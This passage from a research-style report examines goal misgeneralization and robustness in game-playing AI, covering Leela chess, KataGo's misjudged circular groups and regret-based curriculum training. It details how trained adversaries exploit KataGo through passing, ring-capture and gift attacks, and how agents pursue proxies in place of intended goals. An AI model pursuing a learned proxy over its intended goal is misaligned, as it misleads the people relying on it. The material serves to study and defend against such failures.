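The policy learns to copy how often the search visits each move, so a bad training target might have taught it to reject the sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search with the original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the policy would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and the policy carried over a preference that was sensible in the positions it had trained on.

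In play, enough search also finds most of the solutions, but the policy's error makes this slower. Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 0.60 and a winning sacrifice 0.05. The quiet move has an average value of 0.3, an untried move starts with a value of 0, and the constant c in the search rule is 1.5. Ignoring all other moves, AlphaGo Zero's rule first tries the sacrifice after 36 simulations. If the sacrifice had a probability of 0.20, the rule would first try it after 5. If the value output for the resulting position is then 0.9, the search keeps returning to the sacrifice.

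The researchers found the same kind of delay when they compared Leela's final policy with the policy read from the layer before. The final policy needed more search to solve the forgotten puzzles, but the final layer helped on puzzles that the network already solved.

Search can repair the policy in this way only if the value output is right. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) gives examples of both outcomes in endgames with three or four pieces, where tablebases give the true result of every position. In one position, an older Leela network's policy gave a slightly higher probability to a queen move that only drew than to the winning move. Its value output rated the position after the winning move much higher, and a few simulations corrected the choice. In another, the policy ranked a winning pawn move first, but the value output rated the position after a drawing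 king move higher. The search switched to the king move and still chose it after 1,600 simulations. It settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700.

### A goal of safety, or a rule of thumb?

Leela's habit resembles goal misgeneralization in several ways. Avoiding risk usually helps a player win, but the habit persists in rare positions where it doesn't help, and the network keeps its general skill there. One could also predict many of its errors on the forgotten puzzles by assuming that it chooses the safer move.

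But the network got all of those puzzles wrong. Across the broader set, it solves 88.6%, and about a quarter of the solved puzzles involve a sacrifice. A player whose objective was safety should have declined many of those sacrifices. The hypothesis that the network plays to win but gives risky moves too little probability explains both the successes and the failures.

The value output also supports this description, because it nearly always favours the correct move, and more search usually leads to that move. If it gave high values to safe positions for their own sake, a longer search would find safer positions and move further from the sacrifice. The habit therefore looks like a biased rule of thumb in the policy, which affects which moves the program considers first but not which results it counts as good.

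This judgement could change if someone tested the network without search, using positions that keep the same safe alternative but make the win steadily easier to see. A network following a biased rule of thumb should switch to the winning move as the win becomes obvious. If it kept choosing the safe move even when it could give mate at once, it would be better described as pursuing safety.

### Unfamiliar boards and a new objective

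*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests a network with 270 million weights on boards it could not have seen in training. The network learned to copy Stockfish's chosen move in about 525 million positions. It received no reward for winning, so any wrong goal it learned could not have come from reinforcement learning. The experiment can still show whether legal play, skill and adaptation to a new objective occur without one another in an unfamiliar situation.

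The researchers removed every training position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, and every position in which one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on the removed positions and on stranger ones. Nothing prevented the network from choosing illegal moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
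|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the kinds removed from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network still followed the rules well in the unfamiliar puzzles, making only four illegal moves. Each moved a piece that was shielding the network's king from attack. In one, the network moved its queen to a square that would have given checkmate, but this exposed its own king.

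The last column is harder to interpret because the number of good moves varies between positions. A puzzle usually has one, while a starting position has several. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, the network's move was among Stockfish's first ten choices 88.8% of the time. With up to four rooks and fifteen knights against a lone king, many different moves may win, so the network's 2.0% match with Stockfish, or 13.8% with its first ten choices, doesn't show how often it would have failed to win.

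Full games give a better measure of skill. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, its ratings were almost the same in the two games (1550 and 1571). The researchers suggest that in Chess960 human players can't rely on memorized openings either, while Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way in both games. The objective in Chess960 is still checkmate, so the worse tournament result reflects a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal.

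The chess variant Horde changes the objective for one side. White has 36 pawns and no king, and tries to checkmate Black as usual. Black has the normal pieces and wins by capturing everything White has. The network chose legal moves 97.2% of the time as Black and 94.7% as White. It came last in the tournament, behind five versions of a Stockfish program adapted for chess variants.

Mészáros and colleagues report that the network won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, and infer that it had adapted to the value of capturing. The first number doesn't match their table of results, which lists 205 wins for the network's opponents as White. The paper reports no draws, which leaves 45 wins for the network as Black. The 76 appears to be its total for both colours.

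Even the difference between 45 and 31 is weak evidence of adaptation. The same table shows that when the Stockfish programs played one another, Black won 613 of 1,000 games, so the rules seem to favour Black. Taking undefended pawns is also good play in ordinary chess, so a network that kept its old habits would capture many of White's pawns and make progress towards the new objective by accident.

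Horde reverses the usual test for a proxy because capturing, normally a means of winning, is Black's winning condition. To test whether the network adapts, researchers would need positions in which ordinary good play and the new objective call for different moves, such as a choice between making Black's king safer and taking the last few pawns. They would also have to indicate in the network's input that the rules had changed, since the input described the board but did not name the game, and the network's weights stayed fixed during play. Without that information, a failure to adapt would show that the network applied what it had learned about ordinary chess, not that it had learned the wrong objective for ordinary chess.

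### Wasting time in won endgames

A strong program can also look as if it has the wrong goal when it doesn't. In 2020, Oliver Brausch, who wrote another chess program, posted a game between Leela and Stockfish in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018). By his account, Leela had a won position from move 40 but didn't give checkmate until move 192. On move 135 it promoted a pawn to a rook, although a queen is stronger. On move 143 it moved its rook and let Stockfish's king take its last knight. It then moved its king and rook around the board for dozens of moves.

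Leela's reward offers a simpler explanation for giving up the knight than a wish to prolong the game or a loss of skill. Leela follows AlphaZero's method, which gives a reward of 1 for a win however long the game takes, so a program that is certain to win with or without the knight gains no extra reward by keeping it. A discount factor of 0.999 per move would favor faster wins, making a win in 10 moves worth 0.990 and a win in 150 moves worth 0.861.

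If this explanation is right, Leela should stop wasting time when delay threatens the win. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In Brausch's game, the last capture was on move 143, and Leela checkmated on its 49th move after that. Brausch adds that Leela generally plays such endgames properly only when the rule is about to apply. A program with the goal of prolonging games could also play this way, since a draw would end the game, but indifference to speed explains the play without assuming that extra goal.

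One game and a poster's impression are limited evidence. The tablebase study measured Leela's play in all three- and four-piece endgames where a wrong move was possible, apart from trivial types. It counted a mistake only if a move changed the true result, so a slow win was correct. The figures below are for the strong version of the network:

| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
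|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against lone king | 20,743 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against lone king | 24,692 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against lone king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

Without search, a weak version from early in training made 109 mistakes with queen against lone king and 474,896 with pawn against pawn. More training and more search each removed most of the errors. With a queen or a rook against a lone king, the strong network never threw away the win, even though a careless queen move can easily cause stalemate. These results are strong evidence that the strong network's aimless play does not come from a lack of skill in such endings.

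They don't show that the program always goes on to win. In every position, a player could choose a move that preserves the win and still make no progress before the fifty-move rule gave a draw. Haque and colleagues left open how often this would happen.

Leela's users disagreed about whether the style needed fixing. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a thread in the Leela forum, one contributor defended giving pieces away when the result stays the same, because ratings depend on points and not on material. Others objected that this wastes chances in drawn positions, where a weaker opponent might still make a mistake. Training and use do differ in this respect. In self-play, the opponent is as strong as the program, so training does little to make the value output distinguish a draw that is hard to hold from an easy one. A program that gives up its queen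 in a drawn position may therefore miss a win against a weaker opponent, even if the sacrifice would have made no difference against an equal one.

The contributors also discussed ways to make Leela finish games sooner. Dietrich Kappe had written a patch that gave the program small bonuses for having more material and for advancing pawns, and found its play "semi-pleasing". Such bonuses directly reward two familiar proxies for winning, so large enough bonuses could make a program take a piece or push a pawn even when doing so gives up a winning position.

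Leela's developers instead added a "moves left" output, which predicts how many moves remain in the game. The program can use this prediction to steer towards quicker results, which the original reward did not favour, without giving captured pieces or advanced pawns any value of their own.

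## Go programs and the circular groups they misjudge

The chess positions where Leela goes wrong came from puzzle collections. In Go, researchers trained opponents to lead the open-source program KataGo into such positions. One opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play better than any human, but loses to human amateurs. KataGo may be pursuing something other than winning, or it may be misjudging who is winning.

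### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

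A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the usual computer rules, each side scores one point for every stone it has on the board and one for every empty intersection surrounded only by its stones. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before counting, human players usually agree on which stones could not have escaped capture and remove these "dead" stones.

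### Training an opponent against one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents, called adversaries, against a KataGo network with fixed weights. Each adversary started from random weights and learned by AlphaZero's method, but played KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, the search drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy output.

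At the start of its training, the adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers began with early versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the adversary improved. For the most successful adversary, they then increased KataGo's search step by step. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and about 1 million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

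### The passing exploit

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It surrounded one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo controlled most of the area. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary scored its corner, but KataGo got no points for its much larger area because the adversary's stones were still there.

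In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. It predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86.

Some observers objected that KataGo had only followed human custom, under which the scattered stones would be removed as dead and KataGo would win. Wang and colleagues replied that the rules used in these games were the most common of the several sets KataGo had trained on, and that its network receives the rules as an input. They had also switched off its optional features for human-style play. But the exploit was easy to stop. The adversary stopped winning once KataGo searched with at least 32 simulations per move. The researchers also wrote a patch that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its own permanently safe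 territory, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

### The circular-group exploit

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary first builds a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring, often by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere until it is too late.

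This exploit answers the objection about scoring, because the adversary actually captures the ring and no counting custom would give the game back to KataGo. It also works without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than the best human players when it uses more than 128. With 10 million simulations, KataGo can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

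The adversary is weak against other opponents. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, where it ranked as a beginner. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by playing better Go.

People can learn the exploit too. Another of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo program on the same server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

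### Certain of winning until the last moment

In games it loses this way, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimate passed 90% within the first ten moves. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more gradually.

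More search reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. The expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win. With 1,600 simulations, KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million simulations per move. It chose a losing move in all five even with 1 billion simulations.

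Until search reaches the capture, it is unlikely to examine moves that defend a ring the value output rates as safe. Adversaries trained against more search also learned to set their traps further ahead. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4.

### Counting around a ring

David Wu, KataGo's author, proposed an explanation in the forum thread *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, and Wu describes each layer as passing information only between neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone. For a chain of stones numbered from left to right, the total that stone i receives from its right is

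m(i) = ℓ(i + 1) + m(i + 1)

where ℓ is the number of liberties next to a stone. In a straight chain, the last stone has no neighbour on its right, so the count stops there. A ring has no last stone. Suppose that a ring has 12 stones and 6 liberties, and that each layer passes the totals on by one stone. After 12 layers, every stone has received the correct total of 6. After 24 layers, it has received 12, because the count has gone round twice.

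A network that counted this way would judge a large ring to be much safer than it is. It could also make this mistake with eyes, and the effect might be worse. A group with one eye can be captured, but a network that counted the eye twice would treat the group as permanently safe.

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which would use more of the network's capacity and almost never improve its results. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

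The best evidence for this account is that the misjudgement disappeared when Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the group inside it surrounded. One participant in the thread doubted that the explanation was complete, since KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu answered that this supports the explanation, because KataGo fails specifically when a large ring is present. He was more than 70% confident in the general account, that a convolutional network was trained on too few examples.

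Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, enough to break the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, but there was no similar difference in earlier layers. In a control pair where the ring was already broken, these channels didn't stand out.

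The same channels changed most when KataGo trained on circular positions, which links them to the error but doesn't show that they cause it. The researchers didn't patch or steer them, and they note that the problem may start in an earlier layer.

### Other Go programs, and a transformer

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, a Go program with a design similar to KataGo's, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players would almost never beat either program at these settings. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Wu set up circular positions by hand for these two programs and a third, MiniGo, and found that all three badly misjudged the circular groups.

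All these programs use convolutional networks, so that design was an obvious possible cause of the misjudgments. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, in which information can pass between distant parts of the board in a single layer. The program learned entirely from games against itself. With 32,768 simulations per move, it played at about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

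The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 simulations per move. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 simulations per move. The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness.

This result doesn't contradict the other half of Wu's explanation, that self-play rarely produces large rings. The transformer also learned from self-play, so it saw few of them despite its different design. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge the rings correctly.

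### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested the transformer and two other defences. One of these was already part of KataGo's training. Since December 2022, some of its self-play games had started from positions with circular groups, at first 0.08% of them and later a few tenths of a percent.

This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 400 games against the May 2023 network when that network used search. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Later networks lost to further variants of the attack. Each row of this table gives the result for an adversary that had trained against that network or, in the December 2023 rows, against KataGo networks from the same period:

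| Network | Attack | Simulations per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | circular | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | circular | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | circular | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | circular | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | circular | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | circular | 4,096 | 59% |
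| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | circular | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | circular | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a place where KataGo would then need to capture one stone back. The rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group that the adversary would otherwise have lost then survives, and KataGo loses the game. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, but KataGo still gives up the two stones.

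Wu added positions from the gift attack and from the December 2023 circular attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games and the old circular attack won 3% at 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary against the new network. This took the equivalent of 293 days on one graphics processor, less than 1% of what KataGo's training had used by then. The resulting adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 simulations.

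The remaining defence trained the two sides in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest in self-play. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, KataGo usually learned to beat every earlier adversary, but it still lost to new ones. An adversary from outside the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo at ordinary Go, since the original network beat the final one in 66% of games.

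Nearly all the successful attacks used rings, which varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could defend against any of the attacks almost every time. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the kinds of ring it had met without learning a rule that covers them all. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a post about the original attack, had compared such training to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the weak spot. The commenter suspected the convolutional design, but the transformer also lost, which suggests the problem is wider.

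### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has since moved towards transformers itself. The release notes for its May 2026 version, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental code for training them. A version from October 2025 had added an optional feature for studying blind spots. If a user steps forward through a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, its search can use what it found when the user steps back. This helps someone who already knows where to look, but during a game no user is there to point out a circular group.

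Later in 2026, KataGo released transformer networks for general use. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often with the same amount of search. Testing the new networks against adversaries trained to beat them would show whether this improvement in ordinary positions extends to circular groups, since the 2024 transformer also played well until it faced such an adversary.

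### A wrong goal or a wrong count?

Wu calls KataGo's error a misgeneralization, which is true in a broad sense, because a method that worked in training fails on unusual boards. But the error is goal misgeneralization only if KataGo was skilfully pursuing something other than a win.

The main evidence for a capability failure is KataGo's value output. KataGo leaves the ring undefended while it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and playing elsewhere would be reasonable if that estimate were right. When its search reaches the capture, it often changes its move. When Leela missed sacrifices, its value output usually favoured the winning move but its policy chose another, whereas KataGo's policy and value output are both wrong about the ring. KataGo's value output was also wrong in the passing exploit, where it passed because it expected to win by more than 100 points.

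KataGo builds a large lead on the rest of the board and loses only by misjudging one circular group. This is an unusual capability failure because it is limited to one skill, so an observer could mistake it for the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

One can also argue that the network learned a proxy. If Wu is right, it estimates a group's safety from a count that is almost always correct in training but wrong for large rings, and then plays consistently according to that count. The critic in CoinRun made a similar mistake when it assigned a high value to the end wall. A program that pursued the apparent safety of its groups for its own sake would lose in this way, because it would not defend a ring that already looked safe.

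Strong Go players often give up a group to gain more elsewhere, and a program that refused to do so would lose many training games. Self-play therefore penalizes valuing safe groups above winning, but it hardly ever penalizes miscounting a large circular group. The hypothesis that KataGo plays to win but miscounts these groups explains both its strength in ordinary games and its losses to the adversary, whereas the hypothesis that it plays for safe groups explains only the losses.

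The definition that Shah and colleagues use also suggests a capability failure, because it requires that a program could quickly learn the intended task. KataGo learned to handle particular rings, but after more than a year of training on them it still lost to new ones. On present evidence, the circular-group failure is best classed as a narrow capability failure caused by a faulty shortcut for judging safety.

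Correcting the count inside the network would not settle the question, because both explanations predict that KataGo would then defend the ring, either to win the game or to keep the group safe. A better test would use positions where KataGo judges the ring correctly but has to give it up to win. For example, the adversary might be about to capture the ring, and KataGo could save it and lose by five points, or abandon it and win by taking a larger area elsewhere. The tester would have to switch off the search and use only positions where the value output rates both moves correctly. If KataGo gave up the ring, that would support the explanation that it plays to win and miscounts. If it kept saving rings when its own value output favoured giving them up, group safety would have become a goal in its own right.

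## Changing the training so that the proxy stops paying

When KataGo's developers added circular positions to its training, the program learned to handle the ones it had trained on but still lost in new ones. The same method, adding situations in which the old habit loses, has worked better for correcting wrong goals in video-game agents.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin was placed randomly during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, and larger shares reduced this further. They separately counted how often each agent died or got stuck, because an agent that was too clumsy to reach the end could otherwise seem to have stopped pursuing the wrong goal.

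The original training levels varied widely in obstacles, enemies and layout, which taught the agent to get through levels it had never seen. But running right led to the coin in every training level, so none of them penalized it. Moving the coin in some levels adds that penalty. The agent also hits some moved coins by accident, which probably helps it learn to look for the coin. If 2% of levels have a moved coin and training updates the weights after every 64 episodes, 73% of the batches include at least one such level.

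The maze agent was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions helped, but the agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. It probably lost very little reward by doing so, since an agent that heads for the corner will soon find cheese a few squares away. At a discount of 0.999 per step, ten extra steps reduce the reward by about 1%. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin usually loses the whole reward. The effect of adding levels therefore depends on how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy in them, as well as on how many are added.

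### Training for the worst level

In both experiments the designers knew the proxy and moved the reward away from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training objective that should find the right levels even if nobody has thought of the proxy. It relies on regret, the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn on a level and the reward that the agent's policy earns there:

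G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level and V is the expected reward, with later rewards discounted. If we ignore the discount, an agent that misses a reachable coin worth 10 has a regret of 10. On a level where walls block every route to the coin, the agent's regret is 0, because no policy could have done better.

Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. The alternative, minimax expected regret, looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix that is worst for it:

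min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any mix of the available levels. One can picture an adversary that chooses levels while the agent trains on them. As long as the agent ignores moved coins, levels with moved coins have high regret, so the adversary keeps choosing them.

The theory concerns a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, in which levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rarer in training than in later use. If these levels' share of training is no larger than the tolerance ε, ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy, as in the invented coin game, which had one such level in 200.

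Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if minimax training brings a policy's worst regret within ε of the lowest achievable, the policy earns within ε of the best possible reward on every mix of the available levels. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst regret is 0. The trained policy's worst regret is therefore at most ε, and its regret on any mix cannot exceed its worst. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best on every mix satisfies the minimax condition.

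In the invented coin game, the end-seeking policy has an average regret of 0.05, half the tolerance of 0.1. But its worst regret is 10, a hundred times the tolerance, so minimax training would reject it.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The available levels include those that the agent will meet later, and the developers can train on them.
- The reward is correct on those levels, including the rare ones.
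- The adversary finds the mix with the highest regret. If it only comes within η of the highest, the agent's possible shortfall grows from ε to ε + η.
- The agent can see everything relevant about the level. If cheese lies behind one of two identical doors, no policy can always choose correctly, and the guarantee weakens.

The designer doesn't need to know the proxy, but the theorem gives no method for finding the worst levels or for training a policy that does well on them.

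The adversary's objective also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized the agent's reward instead of maximizing its regret, and it filled about 80% of its collection with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. Only about 18% of the ordinary training mazes were unsolvable. The agents learned so little that they failed even on ordinary levels.

### Three mazes

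To test practical versions of the idea, the researchers built three games on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it usually lies on a dish, and reaching either object ends the episode. The third game was their version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% as extremes, and compared three ways of choosing levels for PPO:

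- Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws new levels from a fixed mix.
- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels from the same mix but stores those with the highest estimated regret, up to 4,096 of them, and trains the agent on the stored levels.
- ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by adding or removing walls, and keeps the copies with high regret.

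Storing levels can make rare ones more common. Suppose one level in 1,000 is distinguishing and the program draws 256 levels at a time. After 1,000 draws, it will have drawn about 256 distinguishing levels. If the agent keeps failing them and they all stay in storage, they make up 6% of the stored levels, compared with 0.1% of the levels drawn. ACCEL can increase their number further by copying them.

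The researchers also compared two ways of estimating regret. One used a graph algorithm to calculate the best possible reward on each level exactly, which is feasible only because the games are simple. The other used the highest reward the agent had ever earned on the level instead.

| Game | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Result of the regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | all prevented the failure at 1%, and some did so at lower shares |
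| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | most did better than ordinary training at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | ACCEL did well with exact regret, but worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination. It performed well in all three games at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was generally the least reliable, though in Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret was even less reliable. Some agents also still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

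The share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needs can vary a lot with the game and with what the agent sees. In CoinRun, 2% was enough for a large improvement. In the dish game, the agent received its image as a stack of grids, one marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. When the researchers cut the six to one, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. The repeated grids made the dish easier to learn from, much as a salient colour or shape does, but they hardly affected how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels.

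Training for longer helped less than choosing better levels. In the dish game, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy at a share of 1 in 1,000 when it continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods took longer per run, about 80 minutes instead of 40 on the same graphics processor for the two cheese games, because they have to try out levels before training on them.

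No method can amplify distinguishing levels that never appear. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese anywhere, or change the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented the failure even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. So the designer doesn't need to know the proxy, but the level generator must be able to vary whatever separates the proxy from the goal. If the cheese is always in the corner, for example, the generator must be able to move the cheese and not just the walls.

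### Estimating regret

Outside simple games, the weakest part of these methods is the estimate of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that calculating exact regret requires the optimal policy, which is what training is supposed to find. Using the agent's own best result instead can hide a wrong goal. If the mouse always goes to the corner and has never reached the cheese in some maze, its best result there is 0. The estimated regret is therefore also 0, and the adversary ignores the maze that would correct the agent.

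Something similar probably happened in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to open many by chance. Its best result stays low and doesn't show how much better it could have done.

One alternative is to train a second agent for comparison. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an earlier method, PAIRED, in which a level generator searches for levels where one agent, the antagonist, earns more reward than another, the protagonist. PAIRED uses the difference between their rewards as its estimate of regret. This can expose a wrong goal if the antagonist finds the cheese, but if both agents have learned to go to the corner, the difference is 0 again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a separate policy of this kind as one way to improve their estimates.

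Another option is to choose levels that the agent solves some of the time but has not mastered, a property called learnability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this might also reduce goal misgeneralization, though they did not test it. It would probably work best where the agent sometimes reaches the true goal by accident, as in CoinRun, because a level where the agent always follows the proxy and fails has no learnability.

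Estimating regret was still an open problem in 2026. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that existing estimates were not good enough to identify the most difficult levels or to train a level generator. It also notes that storing and replaying levels works in small environments but becomes harder as they grow. Regret can be calculated exactly in chess endgames with few pieces, because tablebases give the best possible result. If a network takes the knight and gives stalemate in a won position, its regret is the difference between a win and a draw.

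### A language model as judge

Regret training also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to do without one by having a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, judge the agent's behaviour. They used the maze game with the cheese near the upper right corner and worked in four steps:

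1. They trained an agent on the game's own reward for two thirds of 75 million steps, then showed GPT-4 written descriptions of 300 of its runs and asked how it might fail elsewhere. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.
2. They put the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 runs, and asked GPT-4 which run it preferred in each of 1,800 pairs. It tended to favour whichever run came second, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.
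3. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences.
4. They finished training the agent in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the game's reward.

The reward model assigns a number to each step. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two runs, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

When the reward model clearly preferred one run, GPT-4 agreed at least 95% of the time, but the reward model captured only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

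The researchers compared this agent with one trained on the game's reward throughout, for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could be. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent with feedback earned more reward for seven sizes and about the same for three. The improvement was greatest at size 4. At size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, feedback made no difference because the last stage of training used mazes where both goals still led to the same square. With large regions there was less to correct. Mixing the two rewards equally removed the benefit for regions smaller than size 4.

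GPT-4 was much better at judging runs than at solving mazes. It correctly judged whether a run reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases. Half of those runs were successes, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of them needing three moves or fewer. A judge can therefore be useful without being able to do the task, though these figures are for a 2023 model and don't show what language models can do now.

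The evidence for the method is limited. The paper describes only one agent trained each way, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. It also omits the most informative comparison, which would replace GPT-4's preferences with those of a simple program that checks whether the mouse reached the cheese. That would show how much of the remaining failure came from GPT-4's mistakes and how much from returning the agent to mazes where following the proxy was still rewarded. Correcting the agent before two thirds of its training is over may also help, since early goals persisted through later training in Brown and Young's experiments.

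### Asking a mentor

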